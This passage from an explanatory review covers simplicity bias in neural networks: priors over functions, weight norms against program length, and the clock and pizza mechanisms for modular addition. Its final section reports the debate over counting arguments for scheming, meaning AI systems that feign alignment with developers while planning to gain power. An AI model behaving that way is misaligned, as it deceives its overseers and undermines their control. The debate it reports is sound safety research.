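They compared the predictions with 1,000 training runs for each case. The predicted distributions of complexity were close to the observed ones for simple and complex targets, different training set sizes, and both values of σ_w. Using one or 50 functions instead of five changed little. The formula doesn't involve SGD, so its success makes it unlikely that the poor results at σ_w = 8 were only a side effect of starting from large weights.

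The formula has no derivation. It multiplies the total probability of a complexity level by the fit of the few best functions at that level, as if those functions had a typical share of the prior. Mingard and colleagues say it would be interesting to find a justification for this. The formula also predicts only how complex the learned function will be, not which function it will be.

For squared-error loss, they also compared their results with those of a Gaussian process, which they approximated by training only the last layer of a network 16,384 units wide. The distributions of complexity were similar, which suggests that network width matters little at this level of detail, although it could still affect the error.

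### Handwritten digits and photographs

Mingard and colleagues found the same pattern with images. They trained fully connected tanh networks with layers of 200 units on 1,000 images from MNIST or 5,000 from CIFAR10. All the networks fitted their training images perfectly, but the error on new images increased with σ_w and with the number of layers. Increasing either one pushes a network further into the chaotic regime.

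For MNIST, they also estimated the prior over the critical sample ratio, the fraction of images close to a boundary between classes. Random networks with larger weights had higher ratios. When the researchers replaced a quarter or half of the training labels with random ones, the more strongly biased network's advantage shrank, as it had for complex Boolean targets.

These results show that the effect extends beyond 128-bit strings. But the networks were too large for the predicted posterior to be calculated, and the critical sample ratio measures smoothness. The experiments therefore support the claim that a bias towards smooth functions helps with images, but they do not test whether the learned functions have short programs.

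Mingard and colleagues could weaken the bias, but they could not make it much stronger than that of an ordinary ReLU network. They also claim only to explain why large networks generalize at all. They think SGD may add other useful biases, particularly by learning which features of the data matter.

### Learning the activation function

Weakening the bias did harm in the experiments with σ_w. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, looked for tasks where weakening it helps. They used an algorithm to design the activation function for each dataset. The function consisted of straight segments between about 50 points, whose heights the algorithm could adjust. An inner loop trained a network with the current activation function, and an outer loop changed the function to reduce the error on held-out data. Each round began with new random weights so that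 the function could not specialize to one starting point.

*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* measures the complexity of trained networks by their total variation, which is the sum of the absolute changes in the output over small steps along a straight line between two training examples. This is another measure of smoothness, and the paper's supplement shows that it closely tracks a measure based on Fourier frequencies.

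For image classification, the learned activation functions were barely better than ReLU. When the search started from ReLU, it produced a smooth variant much like the widely used GELU. Teney and colleagues suggest that researchers found this design by trial and error because they developed networks largely on image tasks.

The results changed when the network was given the same images and classes but had to output the class as a number on a continuous scale, with a target of 7 for a picture of a seven. The learned activation functions now improved accuracy and produced less smooth networks. The table gives accuracies for networks with four hidden layers, after rounding the output to the nearest class. The last column averages the results for the functions learned on the other three datasets.

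| Dataset | ReLU | Function learned on this dataset | Functions learned on the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 76.7% | 79.7% | 61.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 73.9% | 75.1% | 73.6% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 42.9% | 54.1% | 40.6% |
| CIFAR10 | 16.1% | 22.6% | 20.4% |

Except on CIFAR10, activation functions learned on other datasets did worse on average than ReLU. The gains therefore come mostly from fitting the bias to a particular dataset rather than from a general shift towards complex functions. On SVHN, networks with ReLU and networks with learned activation functions reached different accuracies at the same total variation, so total variation does not capture everything that affects accuracy.

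Tables of data, with columns such as prices or dates, are also difficult for neural networks. A small change in one column, such as the day of the week, can change the answer abruptly. On 16 such datasets, ordinary ReLU networks were generally less accurate than decision trees, which split the data at sharp thresholds. Learned activation functions closed the gap, and learning a separate function for each input column worked best. The level of complexity that gave the best accuracy varied between datasets, and ReLU was already close to it for some.

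For one of these datasets, Teney and colleagues also changed the trained parameters in random directions and measured the complexity of the resulting networks. The altered versions of the most accurate network were much more complex than the trained network, and more complex than altered versions of a ReLU network. This suggests that the new activation functions make complex functions more common in parameter space, though the test covers only parameters near those of trained networks.

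Activation functions could also influence which of two features a network used. In images that combined an MNIST digit with a CIFAR10 photograph, both parts predicted the label. ReLU networks relied on the digit and did no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. An activation function learned specifically to counter this made the network rely more on the photograph, but with enough further training the network again relied mainly on the digit.

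The last group of tasks involved operations such as adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by 27. ReLU networks often show grokking on these tasks, fitting the training examples long before they generalize. A learned activation function nearly eliminated this delay, and networks reached high test accuracy about ten times faster. The learned function looked like a sine wave whose frequency depended on the divisor. A single function learned on 22 such tasks together averaged 61.5 percent, against 19.9 percent for ReLU, on a score that compares each result with the best for its task.

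Teney and colleagues attribute these improvements to a prior for more complex functions. That is true if complexity means a lack of smoothness. But a very short program can add two numbers and take a remainder, and a sine wave is also easy to describe. On these tasks, the learned activation functions may well have moved the network closer to a preference for short programs.

Even so, no choice of activation function can make remainder addition itself probable in a random network of this type. The network receives each number as 27 inputs, only one of which is on, so the input doesn't encode the fact that 3 comes between 2 and 4. Every relabelling of the two numbers therefore gives an equally probable function, by the reordering argument used for palindromes. There are 27! × 27!/27, or about 4 × 10^54, different functions in this family, so each has a probability of at most about 2 × 10^−55.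 If the learned activation function helps through the prior, it must do so by raising the probability of the whole family, leaving the training examples to determine which member is correct.

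## Small weights and short programs, 2023 to 2026

A language model writes its output one symbol at a time, so researchers can test directly whether it favours sequences with short descriptions. Experiments first published in 2023 found a clear preference in trained models and a much weaker one in untrained models. Later work looked at weight size instead. A 2026 theorem shows that, in one kind of network, the smallest weights that can compute a function depend on the length of the function's shortest program, but this result does not extend to the prior P(f).

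### Sequences from short expressions

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, tested GPT-3, a family of language models from 2020. They generated number sequences from small arithmetic expressions that combine 2 and the position i by addition, multiplication and integer division. For example, the sequence for (2 + i) × i begins 0, 3, 8, 15. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest code for an expression that generates it. This measure, unlike Kolmogorov complexity, is computable, because one can list all the small expressions.

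The probability that GPT-3 gave to the first 30 digits of a sequence fell roughly exponentially with the sequence's complexity, much as it does under Solomonoff's universal prior. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, gave simple sequences a higher probability than much smaller models did. But training could have created this preference for simple sequences, because counting and square numbers are more common in the text the models learned from than the values of longer expressions.

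Goldblum and colleagues examined the architecture alone by using untrained GPT-2 models. They generated a million sequences of ten tokens, drawing new random weights for each sequence and limiting the model to two tokens, written here as 0 and 1. They now measured complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces the sequence when repeated, so 0000000000 scores 1 and 0101010101 scores 2. Sequences with low scores were exponentially more probable. This score detects only repetition, so 0000011111 gets the maximum of 10 even though a short program can print it.

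They also generated 100,000 sequences of 100 tokens from each model. Uniformly random sequences had an average score of 98.36. The average is below 100 because the end of a random sequence often happens to match its beginning.

| GPT-2 model | Average score, untrained | Average score, trained |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 98.00 | 60.81 |
| Medium | 97.99 | 48.41 |
| Large | 98.00 | 46.34 |

With so many samples, the difference between 98.36 and 98.00 is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. Networks that picked one of the two tokens two thirds of the time, with no other pattern, would lower the average by about the same amount. Even this imbalance would make a constant sequence more than 10^12 times as probable as under uniform choice. The untrained models may strongly prefer some individual sequences, but the imbalance between tokens could explain this on its own. Teney and colleagues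 later found that the repetitiveness of untrained GPT-2 models also depends on the activation function.

In another experiment, Goldblum and colleagues turned tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images with one pixel per feature. A small convolutional network learned to classify the images well, although neighbouring pixels were unrelated. A compression bound guaranteed most of its accuracy. As with other such bounds, the researchers chose the prior rather than deriving it from random networks.

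### Small weights and short formulas

Training usually includes weight decay, which penalizes the sum of the squared weights. If small weights can compute only simple functions, this penalty favours simplicity even where the prior does not. This effect depends on the minimum norm of f, the size of the smallest parameter setting that computes f, whereas P(f) adds up all the settings that compute f.

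In *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data*, Mingard, Seier and colleagues (2025) studied a two-layer network whose minimum norm can be described exactly. Each such network corresponds to a Boolean formula made of clauses joined by "or", such as "x1 and x2 and not x5, or x3 and x4". Mingard's doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), gives the details.

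Each hidden unit computes one clause. Its weights are +1 for each variable that appears without negation, −1 for each negated variable and 0 for the rest. Its bias is 1 minus the number of +1 weights. For "x1 and x2 and not x5", the bias is −1, so the sum is 1 + 1 − 0 − 1 = 1 when the clause is true. When the clause is false, the sum is 0 or less and the ReLU outputs 0. The output unit then computes whether any clause is true, and can negate the result.

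Each nonzero weight in the first layer therefore represents one appearance of a variable in the formula. The minimum norm of this layer, measured by the number of nonzero weights, equals the length of the shortest formula. This links small weights exactly to a form of simplicity, but formula length can differ greatly from program length. For example, the parity of k bits needs a formula with k × 2^(k−1) appearances of variables, or 448 for seven bits.

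The link between small weights and short programs also does not determine P(f). In the thesis, Mingard drew every first-layer weight uniformly from −1, 0 and 1. With four inputs, 10^8 draws produced all but 631 of the 65,536 Boolean functions, and the constant functions were the most frequent. But parities were much rarer than functions of the same formula length whose truth tables contain only a few ones.

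With more inputs, random networks mostly compute constant functions. A random clause accepts a given n-bit input with probability (2/3)^n, because each weight is compatible with its input bit with probability 2/3. A network needs at least 2^(n−1) hidden units to express all functions, so the average number of clauses that accept an input is at least (4/3)^n / 2. With seven inputs and 128 hidden units, about seven clauses accept each input on average, and more than 90% of random networks output the same value for every input.

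Since gradient descent does not work directly on such discrete weights, Mingard trained the networks with a random search that favours low error and, optionally, a low norm. The penalty on the norm multiplies the posterior probability of a function by about e^(−λK), where K is the length of the function's shortest formula and λ is the strength of the penalty. This approximation assumes that the lowest-norm weight setting for each function accounts for most of that function's probability.

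With seven input bits, the penalty improved accuracy on parities of up to four bits. For four-bit parity, the search found the shortest formula, which has eight clauses. On seven-bit parity, however, more training data made accuracy worse. An unseen input has the opposite label from all seven of its neighbours, the inputs that differ from it in one bit. If the neighbours are all labelled 0, the shortest formula omits a clause for the unseen input and wrongly labels it 0. If they are all labelled 1, dropping a variable from a neighbour's clause shortens the formula but wrongly labels the unseen input 1.

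### Circuits and residual networks

A circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can reuse an intermediate result, so for some functions it is far more compact than a formula. Combining two bits into their parity takes four gates, so the parity of 100 bits takes about 400. Finding the smallest circuit that fits a set of data is very hard, and no known method is much better than trying every circuit.

Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, argues that neural networks could make this search easier for functions with real-valued outputs. Approximating such a function f more accurately takes a larger circuit. Suppose the smallest circuit that approximates f to within an error ε has about ε^(−γ) gates. With γ = 2, halving the error takes four times as many gates, just as halving the typical error of an average takes four times as many random samples.

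Jacot proved that for γ above 2, the difficulty of a sum of functions is at most a constant times the total difficulty of its terms, however many terms there are. The proof approximates the sum by sampling its terms at random, using many small, crude circuits and a few large, accurate ones. The set of functions below a given difficulty is therefore approximately convex, meaning a mixture of two functions in the set is not much harder than they are. Convexity matters because a step-by-step search on a convex problem cannot get stuck at a poor solution.

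To connect circuits with weights, Jacot used residual networks, where each layer adds its result to its input. In simplified form, the measure of their size is

R(θ) = Σ |θ_i| × ‖∂f_θ/∂θ_i‖,

which multiplies each weight by its influence on the output. If R is small, one can remove most connections at random and rescale the rest. About R²/ε² connections are enough to keep the error below ε, and the pruned network converts into a small circuit. (The rigorous version uses a more complicated measure.) In the other direction, Jacot showed how to combine a sequence of increasingly accurate circuits into one residual network with small R.

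Converting a circuit into a network and back can square the number of gates. If the best circuit has 1,000 gates, minimizing R guarantees only a circuit of about a million gates. The bounds on both sides also include a measure of smoothness. A function with a sudden jump is easy to compute but is not smooth, so networks with small R cannot approximate it well. Jacot describes R as a mix of computability and regularity, so a preference for small R would combine the two kinds of simplicity.

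R also differs from the sum of squares that ordinary weight decay penalizes. Jacot's goal for future work is to find a more practical measure and prove that gradient descent minimizes it.

The table below compares formula length, circuit size and program length for functions of 100 bits. The formula and gate counts are for simple constructions, and some of the functions may have smaller ones.

| Function | Variables in formula | Gates in circuit | Program |
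|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the first bit | 1 | 0 | very short |
| Parity of all bits | about 6 × 10^31 | about 400 | very short |
| Palindrome | 200 | about 250 | very short |
| Same comparison with scrambled pairs | 200 | about 250 | usually about 260 bits longer |

The palindrome formula is short because the network can flip its output, so it only has to list the ways a pair of bits can differ. Scrambling the pairs changes neither the formula's length nor the circuit's size, because the number of operations doesn't depend on the order of the inputs. Only program length distinguishes the palindrome function from its scrambled versions. A program can also use a loop to repeat an operation, whereas a circuit needs a new gate for each step.

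### The smallest looped transformer

An ordinary transformer does a limited amount of computation for each input, which, as Goldblum and colleagues note, prevents it from running many short algorithms. Applying the same layer repeatedly can remove this limit. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) studies looped transformers, which repeatedly apply one block, made of attention and a small two-layer network, to the same sequence. Each pass adds a blank position for memory. The network can write output symbols and control when it stops. Every weight is a multiple of a fixed step δ, up to a fixed maximum.

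Musat proved that for these networks

min ‖θ‖_p^p / δ^p ~ K(f) / log2 K(f).

The minimum is over all networks of this kind, of any width, that compute f. The term ‖θ‖_p^p is the sum of |θ_i|^p over all the weights, which for p = 2 is the sum of squares that weight decay penalizes. The symbol ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows.

Every nonzero weight is at least δ in size, so it adds at least 1 to the left-hand side. The smallest networks use mostly weights of exactly δ, so the left-hand side is close to the number of nonzero weights. For a function whose shortest program has a million bits, the formula gives about 50,000.

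Here f is a function on strings of every length rather than a table of 128 outputs. One program can compute parity for all lengths, so a single looped transformer can too, and its norm does not grow with input length. The same is true of recognizing palindromes.

### From weights to a program

One half of the proof turns a network into a program by listing its nonzero weights. This shows that a network with few nonzero weights cannot compute a function of high Kolmogorov complexity.

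1. Remove all units that have no nonzero incoming weight, since they always output zero. At most about m units remain, so no weight matrix is larger than about m × m.
2. For each matrix, record how many nonzero weights each row contains. A compact code does this in a number of bits proportional to m.
3. For each nonzero weight, record its column, which takes log2 m bits, and its value. The values take a number of bits proportional to the norm.
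4. Add a fixed program that reads the list and simulates the transformer.

If all m nonzero weights have size δ, the program has about m log2 m bits plus a multiple of m. K(f) cannot be larger than this, so m must be at least about K(f)/log2 K(f). Recording each weight's row separately would add log2 m bits per weight, which would double the length of the list and make the two halves of the proof differ by a factor of two.

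### From a program to weights

The other half stores a program in the weights. Each weight can take only a limited number of values, so its value holds a fixed amount of information, but its position holds more as the matrix grows. For example, there are about 2^177 ways to place ten nonzero weights in a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, so their positions can store about 177 bits even if all ten weights equal δ.

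Musat stores a program of n bits in a matrix with about n/(log2 n)² rows and columns, and about n/log2 n entries equal to δ. The network reads the matrix one entry at a time. It keeps one set of units for the current row and another for the current column, with a single unit on in each set. Multiplying the matrix by the column units picks out the current column. The network then subtracts δ from every entry in that column and adds δ back in the current row. After the ReLU, only the entry in the current row can be nonzero.

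Each pass reads one entry and moves to the next. Reading them takes about 11 nonzero weights per row of the matrix, which becomes negligible compared with the stored pattern as n grows. The network writes the entries into its blank positions. Another part of the network, whose size does not depend on the program, decodes them and runs the program by simulating a universal Turing machine.

The weight count approaches the limit slowly. With the matrix size from the proof, a million-bit program needs about 146,000 nonzero weights for the pattern alone, nearly three times the 50,000 the formula gives. The network also needs about 6.3 million passes just to read the matrix. The theorem measures the size of the weights and, like Kolmogorov complexity, does not account for running time.

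For short programs, the additive constant in K(f) can also be larger than the program's length, so the theorem does not determine whether parity has a smaller norm than some other simple function.

### Can training reach the minimum?

Musat also showed that if training reached the global minimum of the loss plus weight decay, the total description of the data would be nearly as short as possible for complex tasks. This description consists of the shortest program for the learned function and the corrections it needs. The result requires the strength of the weight decay to grow with the logarithm of the shortest possible total description length. Fixed weight decay would be too weak for sufficiently complex tasks.

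The theorem does not establish whether gradient descent finds the minimum, and no algorithm can find it in every case. Suppose the training set contains one input, the empty string, and the required output is a string s. The smallest norm of a network that fits this example is close to K(s)/log2 K(s) for complex s. An algorithm that always found this minimum would also estimate K(s) to within a small factor, which is impossible. Training could still get close to the minimum on data that matter in practice, but showing this would require separate evidence.

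### Random weights in looped transformers

To see whether the theorem could extend to the prior, Musat considered increasingly large looped transformers whose weights are drawn independently from a single distribution, which may change as the network grows. The outcome depends on whether the expected number of nonzero weights keeps growing or approaches a finite limit.

If the expected number grows without bound, then for any fixed limit, the probability that a random network's norm stays below it approaches zero as the network grows.

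If the expected number of nonzero weights approaches a finite limit as networks grow, almost all networks produce no output for any input. A network can write a symbol only if some unit has both a nonzero incoming weight and a nonzero weight to the output decision. A few nonzero weights scattered over a huge network almost never include such a pair. If μ of the d weights are expected to be nonzero, the probability that a network ever writes a symbol or stops is at most about 2μ²/d, which is 0.2 percent for μ = 1,000 and d = 1 billion.

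Neither case resembles the universal prior, which gives a 100-bit program a probability of 2^−100 regardless of network size. With few nonzero weights, the combined probability of all functions that produce output falls to zero. With many nonzero weights, simple functions can keep a fixed share of the probability only if networks with large norms compute them. This may happen, since many settings with unused or redundant weights can compute the same function, but Musat leaves open whether it does. The result therefore shows that one cannot use the minimum norm to infer a prior that favours short programs, but it does not rule out such a prior.

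A prior that depends directly on the minimum norm does not solve the problem either. Suppose the probability of a function falls by a constant factor β for each nonzero weight in its smallest network. About m^m functions need m nonzero weights, and each has a probability proportional to β^(−m). Once m is larger than β, the number of functions grows faster than their probabilities fall, so the total is infinite. A similar problem arose in the tanh networks with large weights, where the simplicity bias was too weak to offset the number of complex functions.

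Fully connected networks with the usual initialization are provably biased toward smooth functions. Looped transformers with small weights can compute functions that have short programs, but no one has proved that looped transformers with random weights usually compute such functions.

### Building the preference into the objective

Hinton and van Camp (1993) penalized description length directly instead of relying on weight decay. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, by Shaw and colleagues (2026), does this for transformers. According to Musat, they use transformers' ability to simulate any computer to design a prior over sets of parameters, with probabilities that depend on the algorithmic complexity of the function the parameters compute. They also propose a training objective for finding transformers of low complexity. Because the designers build in the preference for short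 programs, this approach is not evidence that ordinary networks have one.

### Compression and the choice of features

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, asked whether ordinary training behaves as if it were minimizing a description length. In their account, a network chooses the model with the smallest total cost,

L + N × D,

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the model, N is the number of training examples, and D is the average number of extra bits needed to encode a label because the model's predictions are imperfect. L does not depend on N, so a simple but inaccurate model has the lowest cost when data are scarce. A more complex and accurate one takes over when there are enough examples.

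Suppose a model based on colour takes 500 bits to describe and has a loss of 0.30 bits per example, while a model based on shape takes 3,000 bits and has a loss of 0.05. The shape model saves 0.25 bits per example, so it makes up for its extra 2,500 bits after 10,000 examples.

Marty and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits that a network had to classify as smaller or larger than 5. The digits were coloured, and the colour also predicted the label, though less reliably than the shape. Another version had small watermarks at the edge of the image that allowed better predictions, but only if the network learned many separate patterns. As data increase, the network should therefore come to rely on shape over colour, and on the watermarks over shape.

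To estimate L for a feature, they trained a network on data in which only that feature was informative and added up its excess loss on new examples until it had learned the feature, as in prequential coding. They then calculated the amount of data at which two features have equal total description lengths, and compared it with the amount at which networks trained on all features switched from one to the other. Across versions of the task, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. The theory predicts a sudden switch, but the networks changed over gradually.

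More data can therefore make a network less reliable in new settings. If the watermarks no longer match the labels there, a network trained on less data does better because it still relies on shape. Using more distinct watermarks delayed the switch, as the theory predicts.

The experiment supports the idea that networks trade off simplicity against accuracy, but L measures how quickly a network learns a feature, which need not correspond to the length of the shortest program that computes it. A network biased towards smooth functions learns them quickly, so they have a low L. The parity of a long string has a high L for a transformer and a low L for a recurrent network, although its shortest program is the same in both cases.

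## Simple functions and the mechanisms that compute them, 2022 to 2026

A preference for simple functions does not imply a preference for simple mechanisms, because P(f) is the total probability of all parameter settings that compute f, however they compute it. In most experiments, f is also defined only on a fixed list of inputs. Both limits matter when people use the prior to predict how a network reaches its answers or how it will behave in new situations, as in a dispute over whether training is likely to produce deceptive AI systems.

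### The same labels on a finite list

For the seven-bit networks, a function is a table of 128 outputs, one for each possible input. For image networks, a function is only the labels given to a sample of images, such as the 100 test images that Mingard and colleagues usually used to compare training with random sampling. Two networks that disagree on 1 percent of new images have a 37 percent chance of agreeing on all 100, and so of counting as the same function.

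A language model accepts inputs of many lengths, so a table for one length leaves even more of its behavior unspecified. There are 2^256 ways to extend a seven-bit function to eight-bit strings. For example, the parity of all bits and the parity of the first seven bits have the same seven-bit table but disagree on half of all eight-bit strings. We cannot infer from the probability of the seven-bit table which of the two a network would compute on longer strings.

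### Compact and messy implementations

Even if the table is complete, P(f) does not reveal which implementation is typical. The following numbers are invented. Suppose f has one compact implementation, such as a general rule, and the parameter settings that use it have a total probability of 2^−50. Suppose there are also 2^45 messy implementations, each a different patchwork of special cases with a probability of 2^−90. Any one of these is about a trillion times less probable than the compact one, but together they have a probability of 2^45 × 2^−90 = 2^−45. Their share of all the networks that compute f is

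2^−45 / (2^−45 + 2^−50) = 32/33 ≈ 97%.

If the compact implementation had a probability of 2^−45 and the messy ones a combined probability of 2^−50, P(f) would be the same, but 97 percent of the networks that compute f would be compact.

On a universal computer, the constant c in Levin's coding theorem limits how much of P(x) the messy programs can contribute, because the shortest program contributes at least a fraction 2^−c. A share of 1/33 requires a c of just over 5, while a c of 20 would guarantee a share of only about one in a million. The theorem doesn't guarantee a minimum share for ordinary neural networks. Training can also change the shares. For example, weight decay favours implementations with small weights, which may or may not be the compact ones.

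*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) studies deep linear networks, which apply several weight matrices in a row with no nonlinear function in between. Two such networks can compute the same function with different internal representations, which affect how sensitive the networks are to noise and what researchers can read from their hidden units. The smallest example has two weights and computes w2 × w1 × x. It outputs x whether (w1, w2) is (1, 1) or (10, 0.1), but if noise adds 0.1 to w2, the output rises by 10 percent in the first case and doubles in the second.

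### Counting the ways a mechanism can change

*Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) compares two ways of adding numbers modulo p, that is, adding them and taking the remainder on division by p. For each of the p² pairs of numbers, a lookup table stores a separate list of p scores, one per possible answer. A shared rule uses a single list for all pairs and shifts it according to each pair's sum. Both methods can produce exactly the same probabilities.

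Adding the same amount to all the scores in a list leaves the probabilities unchanged, so changing a list's p scores can alter the probabilities in only p − 1 independent ways. The lookup table therefore allows p²(p − 1) independent changes to the predictions, while the shared rule allows only p − 1. For p = 59, these numbers are 201,898 and 58.

The number of independent changes a mechanism allows also affects its volume. If it allows r of them, the region around it where the loss stays below a small value ε has a volume roughly proportional to ε^(r/2). With p = 5, r is 100 for the lookup table and 4 for the shared rule. Making ε 100 times smaller shrinks the region by a factor of 10^100 for the lookup table but only 10^4 for the rule.

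This calculation assumes that the rule's parameters cannot turn it into anything else, so it does not show that shared rules fill far more of parameter space. In an ordinary network, every weight can vary. Lžičař trained one with two hidden layers of 64 tanh units on the complete addition table for p = 5, and it allowed all 100 changes, as did untrained networks with random weights. The count depends on which changes one permits, so it cannot identify the mechanism that training has found.

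Changing a network's internal parts can sometimes distinguish mechanisms that make the same predictions. Lžičař used a compiler to turn two programs into transformers. Both detect the symbol a followed by b, and they agreed at all 98 positions in the 30 possible sequences of up to four symbols. At intermediate steps, the compiler's own description predicted the effect of switching off a component almost perfectly, while mismatched descriptions had a relative error of at least 0.67. Lžičař knew the program in advance, but researchers studying a trained network would first have to find a candidate program.

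### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition is also the best-known case in which trained networks appear to use different mechanisms for the same task. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59. Many of these networks place the numbers around circles, like the hours on a clock face.

In the clock algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had described earlier, the network adds the two angles. On a clock face, 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. They add up to 420 degrees, which is the same position as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock, and 8 + 6 is 2 modulo 12. The network represents angles by their sines and cosines, so adding them requires multiplication, which it can do with attention.

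In the pizza algorithm, the network averages the two points instead. The midpoint of 8 and 6 lies at 210 degrees. The midpoint of 9 and 5 lies in the same direction but closer to the centre, and the midpoint of 1 and 1 lies on the opposite side, at 30 degrees. All pairs that add up to 2 have midpoints on this line through the centre, and doubling either angle gives the position of 2.

ReLU units can compute absolute values, which are enough for the doubling because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) later examined how a trained network carries out this step and described it as numerical integration, which approximates an integral by a finite sum.

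The pizza algorithm fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, such as 10 and 4, because their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. Networks get around this by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from a pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8 percent.

The clock algorithm gives answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), where w is the angle between neighbouring numbers. The pizza algorithm multiplies this score by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, so its confidence depends on how far apart the two inputs are. The two algorithms therefore compute the same function only if "function" means the chosen answer rather than the scores.

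Zhong and colleagues could switch between the "pizza" and "clock" algorithms by adjusting the strength of attention. Networks with nearly constant attention tended to use the pizza algorithm, and those with ordinary attention tended to use the clock algorithm. In wider networks, the change came at a higher attention strength. All the networks compared had perfect validation accuracy.

Many successful networks fitted neither description. Only 34 percent of one-layer transformers with perfect validation accuracy passed a strict test for circular representations, as did between 6 and 12 percent of those with two to four layers. Some of the networks that failed the test arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve. Zhong and colleagues left these algorithms for later study.

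### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) dispute that the clock and the pizza are separate algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they treat both as variants of one approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, a number's remainders on division by 7 and 13 determine its remainder on division by 91. For example, a number that leaves 3 on division by 7 and 10 on division by 13 must leave 10 on division by 91.

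The number 59 is prime, so it has no such factors. According to McCracken and colleagues, the networks instead use groups of numbers that are close together on one of the circles. Each first-layer unit responds when the correct answer is in its group, and combining groups from several circles singles out one answer. The number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues examined hundreds of trained networks, along with a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. They analysed all the first-layer units belonging to the same circle together, rather than one by one. In both the clock and pizza networks, these units arranged the pairs of numbers in a disc of midpoints, as the pizza algorithm requires. They concluded that the clock algorithm is possible in theory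 but "does not occur naturally in practice".

Architecture still made some difference. A network that received the two numbers through separate inputs arranged the pairs on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. A torus can be projected onto the disc, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues regard both as members of one family.

Not everyone has adopted the unifying account. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) mentions it but still cites the clock and pizza as evidence that one task can have several algorithmic solutions. Large language models are harder to analyse. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) finds signs of clock-like addition but could not isolate the computation, and suggests that this method may be one of several the models combine.

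Whether there are one or two algorithms depends partly on how much detail counts as a difference. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that even a single algorithm can correspond to many settings of the weights. The clock and pizza studies also examine trained networks and do not measure how much of parameter space each mechanism fills. Replacing the invented numbers above with real ones would require that measurement.

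### Is training a search for programs?

The 2026 essay *Deep learning as program synthesis* proposes that deep learning works because training searches for simple programs that explain the data. The author uses "program" to mean a solution built from simple pieces that each take only a few inputs. The main evidence comes from networks whose internal workings researchers have analyzed, such as the addition transformers and an image classifier whose car detector combines detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies. The author concedes that clear cases are rare, but argues that researchers may lack the tools to recognize others.

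A lookup table and a trigonometric algorithm for modular addition compute the same function but are different programs, so the author concludes that a network's program must depend on its parameters. This makes programs hard to define, because parameters vary continuously and one program can change gradually into another with no obvious boundary between them. The author hopes to solve this with singular learning theory, which studies directions in which parameters can change without affecting the output.

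In the discussion of the essay, a reader objected that every neural network is already a program and that all networks with the same architecture have the same number of parameters, so it would be clearer to say that training finds simple functions. The author replied that the simplicity of a function makes sense only in terms of its implementations. A function is simple if some short program computes it, but gradient descent has access only to the current implementation and its immediate surroundings.

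How a network implements a function affects its training. In a model that multiplies its input by two weights, the settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function and have the same loss, but a small gradient step changes the output about 50 times as much in the second case. Some measures of a function's simplicity, such as sensitivity and Fourier degree, don't depend on the implementation, because one can calculate them directly from a table of outputs. Kolmogorov complexity does depend on implementations, since it is the length of the shortest program that computes the function, but that program need not resemble anything inside the network.

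The reader also pointed out that the claim to be explained, that networks tend to generalize well, is about the functions they learn, and the author agreed. When asked whether each function could be weighted by P(f), the probability that random parameters compute it, the author thought this might be about 80 percent of the explanation. The author argued that SGD must differ from P(f) in some ways, because SGD would almost never find certain functions that random parameters can produce, such as pseudorandom ones stored directly in the weights.

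Another objection in the discussion was that a universal preference for short programs would not explain why architecture matters so much. The results on symmetry support this objection, since convolutional networks need far less data than fully connected ones on some tasks.

### Counting arguments about scheming

Similar reasoning appears in a debate about AI safety. Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* sets out a counting argument for expecting schemers, AI systems that pretend to share their developers' aims while planning to gain power. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal and still earn high reward in training, because it behaves well for strategic reasons, whereas other systems need fairly specific goals to do so. There are thus "more" schemers, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one.

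Evan Hubinger made a related argument in 2022. If almost any goal can lead a model to scheme, a schemer's goal can be very simple, so a training process that favours simplicity may favour schemers.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, responded with a parody. Suppose a network is trained to add four-digit numbers on 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit the examples. Almost all of them give wrong answers elsewhere. By the same reasoning, training should produce a network that fails on new sums, but in practice networks trained on this task generalize.

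The parody gives every function the same probability, like the unbiased learner in the seven-bit example. It shows that one cannot infer that a kind of function is more likely because it is more numerous, without knowing how training weights the possibilities. But it does not show that schemers would be rare if one weighted systems by their volume in parameter space.

Carlsmith told Belrose and Pope that he found a "hazy" version of the argument more convincing. In that version, he argued only that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is some reason training would avoid it. Belrose and Pope answered that people could once have said the same about overfitting. One commenter agreed that a uniform prior over goals is a bad model, but considered the hazy version weak evidence. Another replied that networks avoid overfitting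 because researchers worked to develop methods that prevent it, whereas nobody yet knows which methods would prevent scheming.

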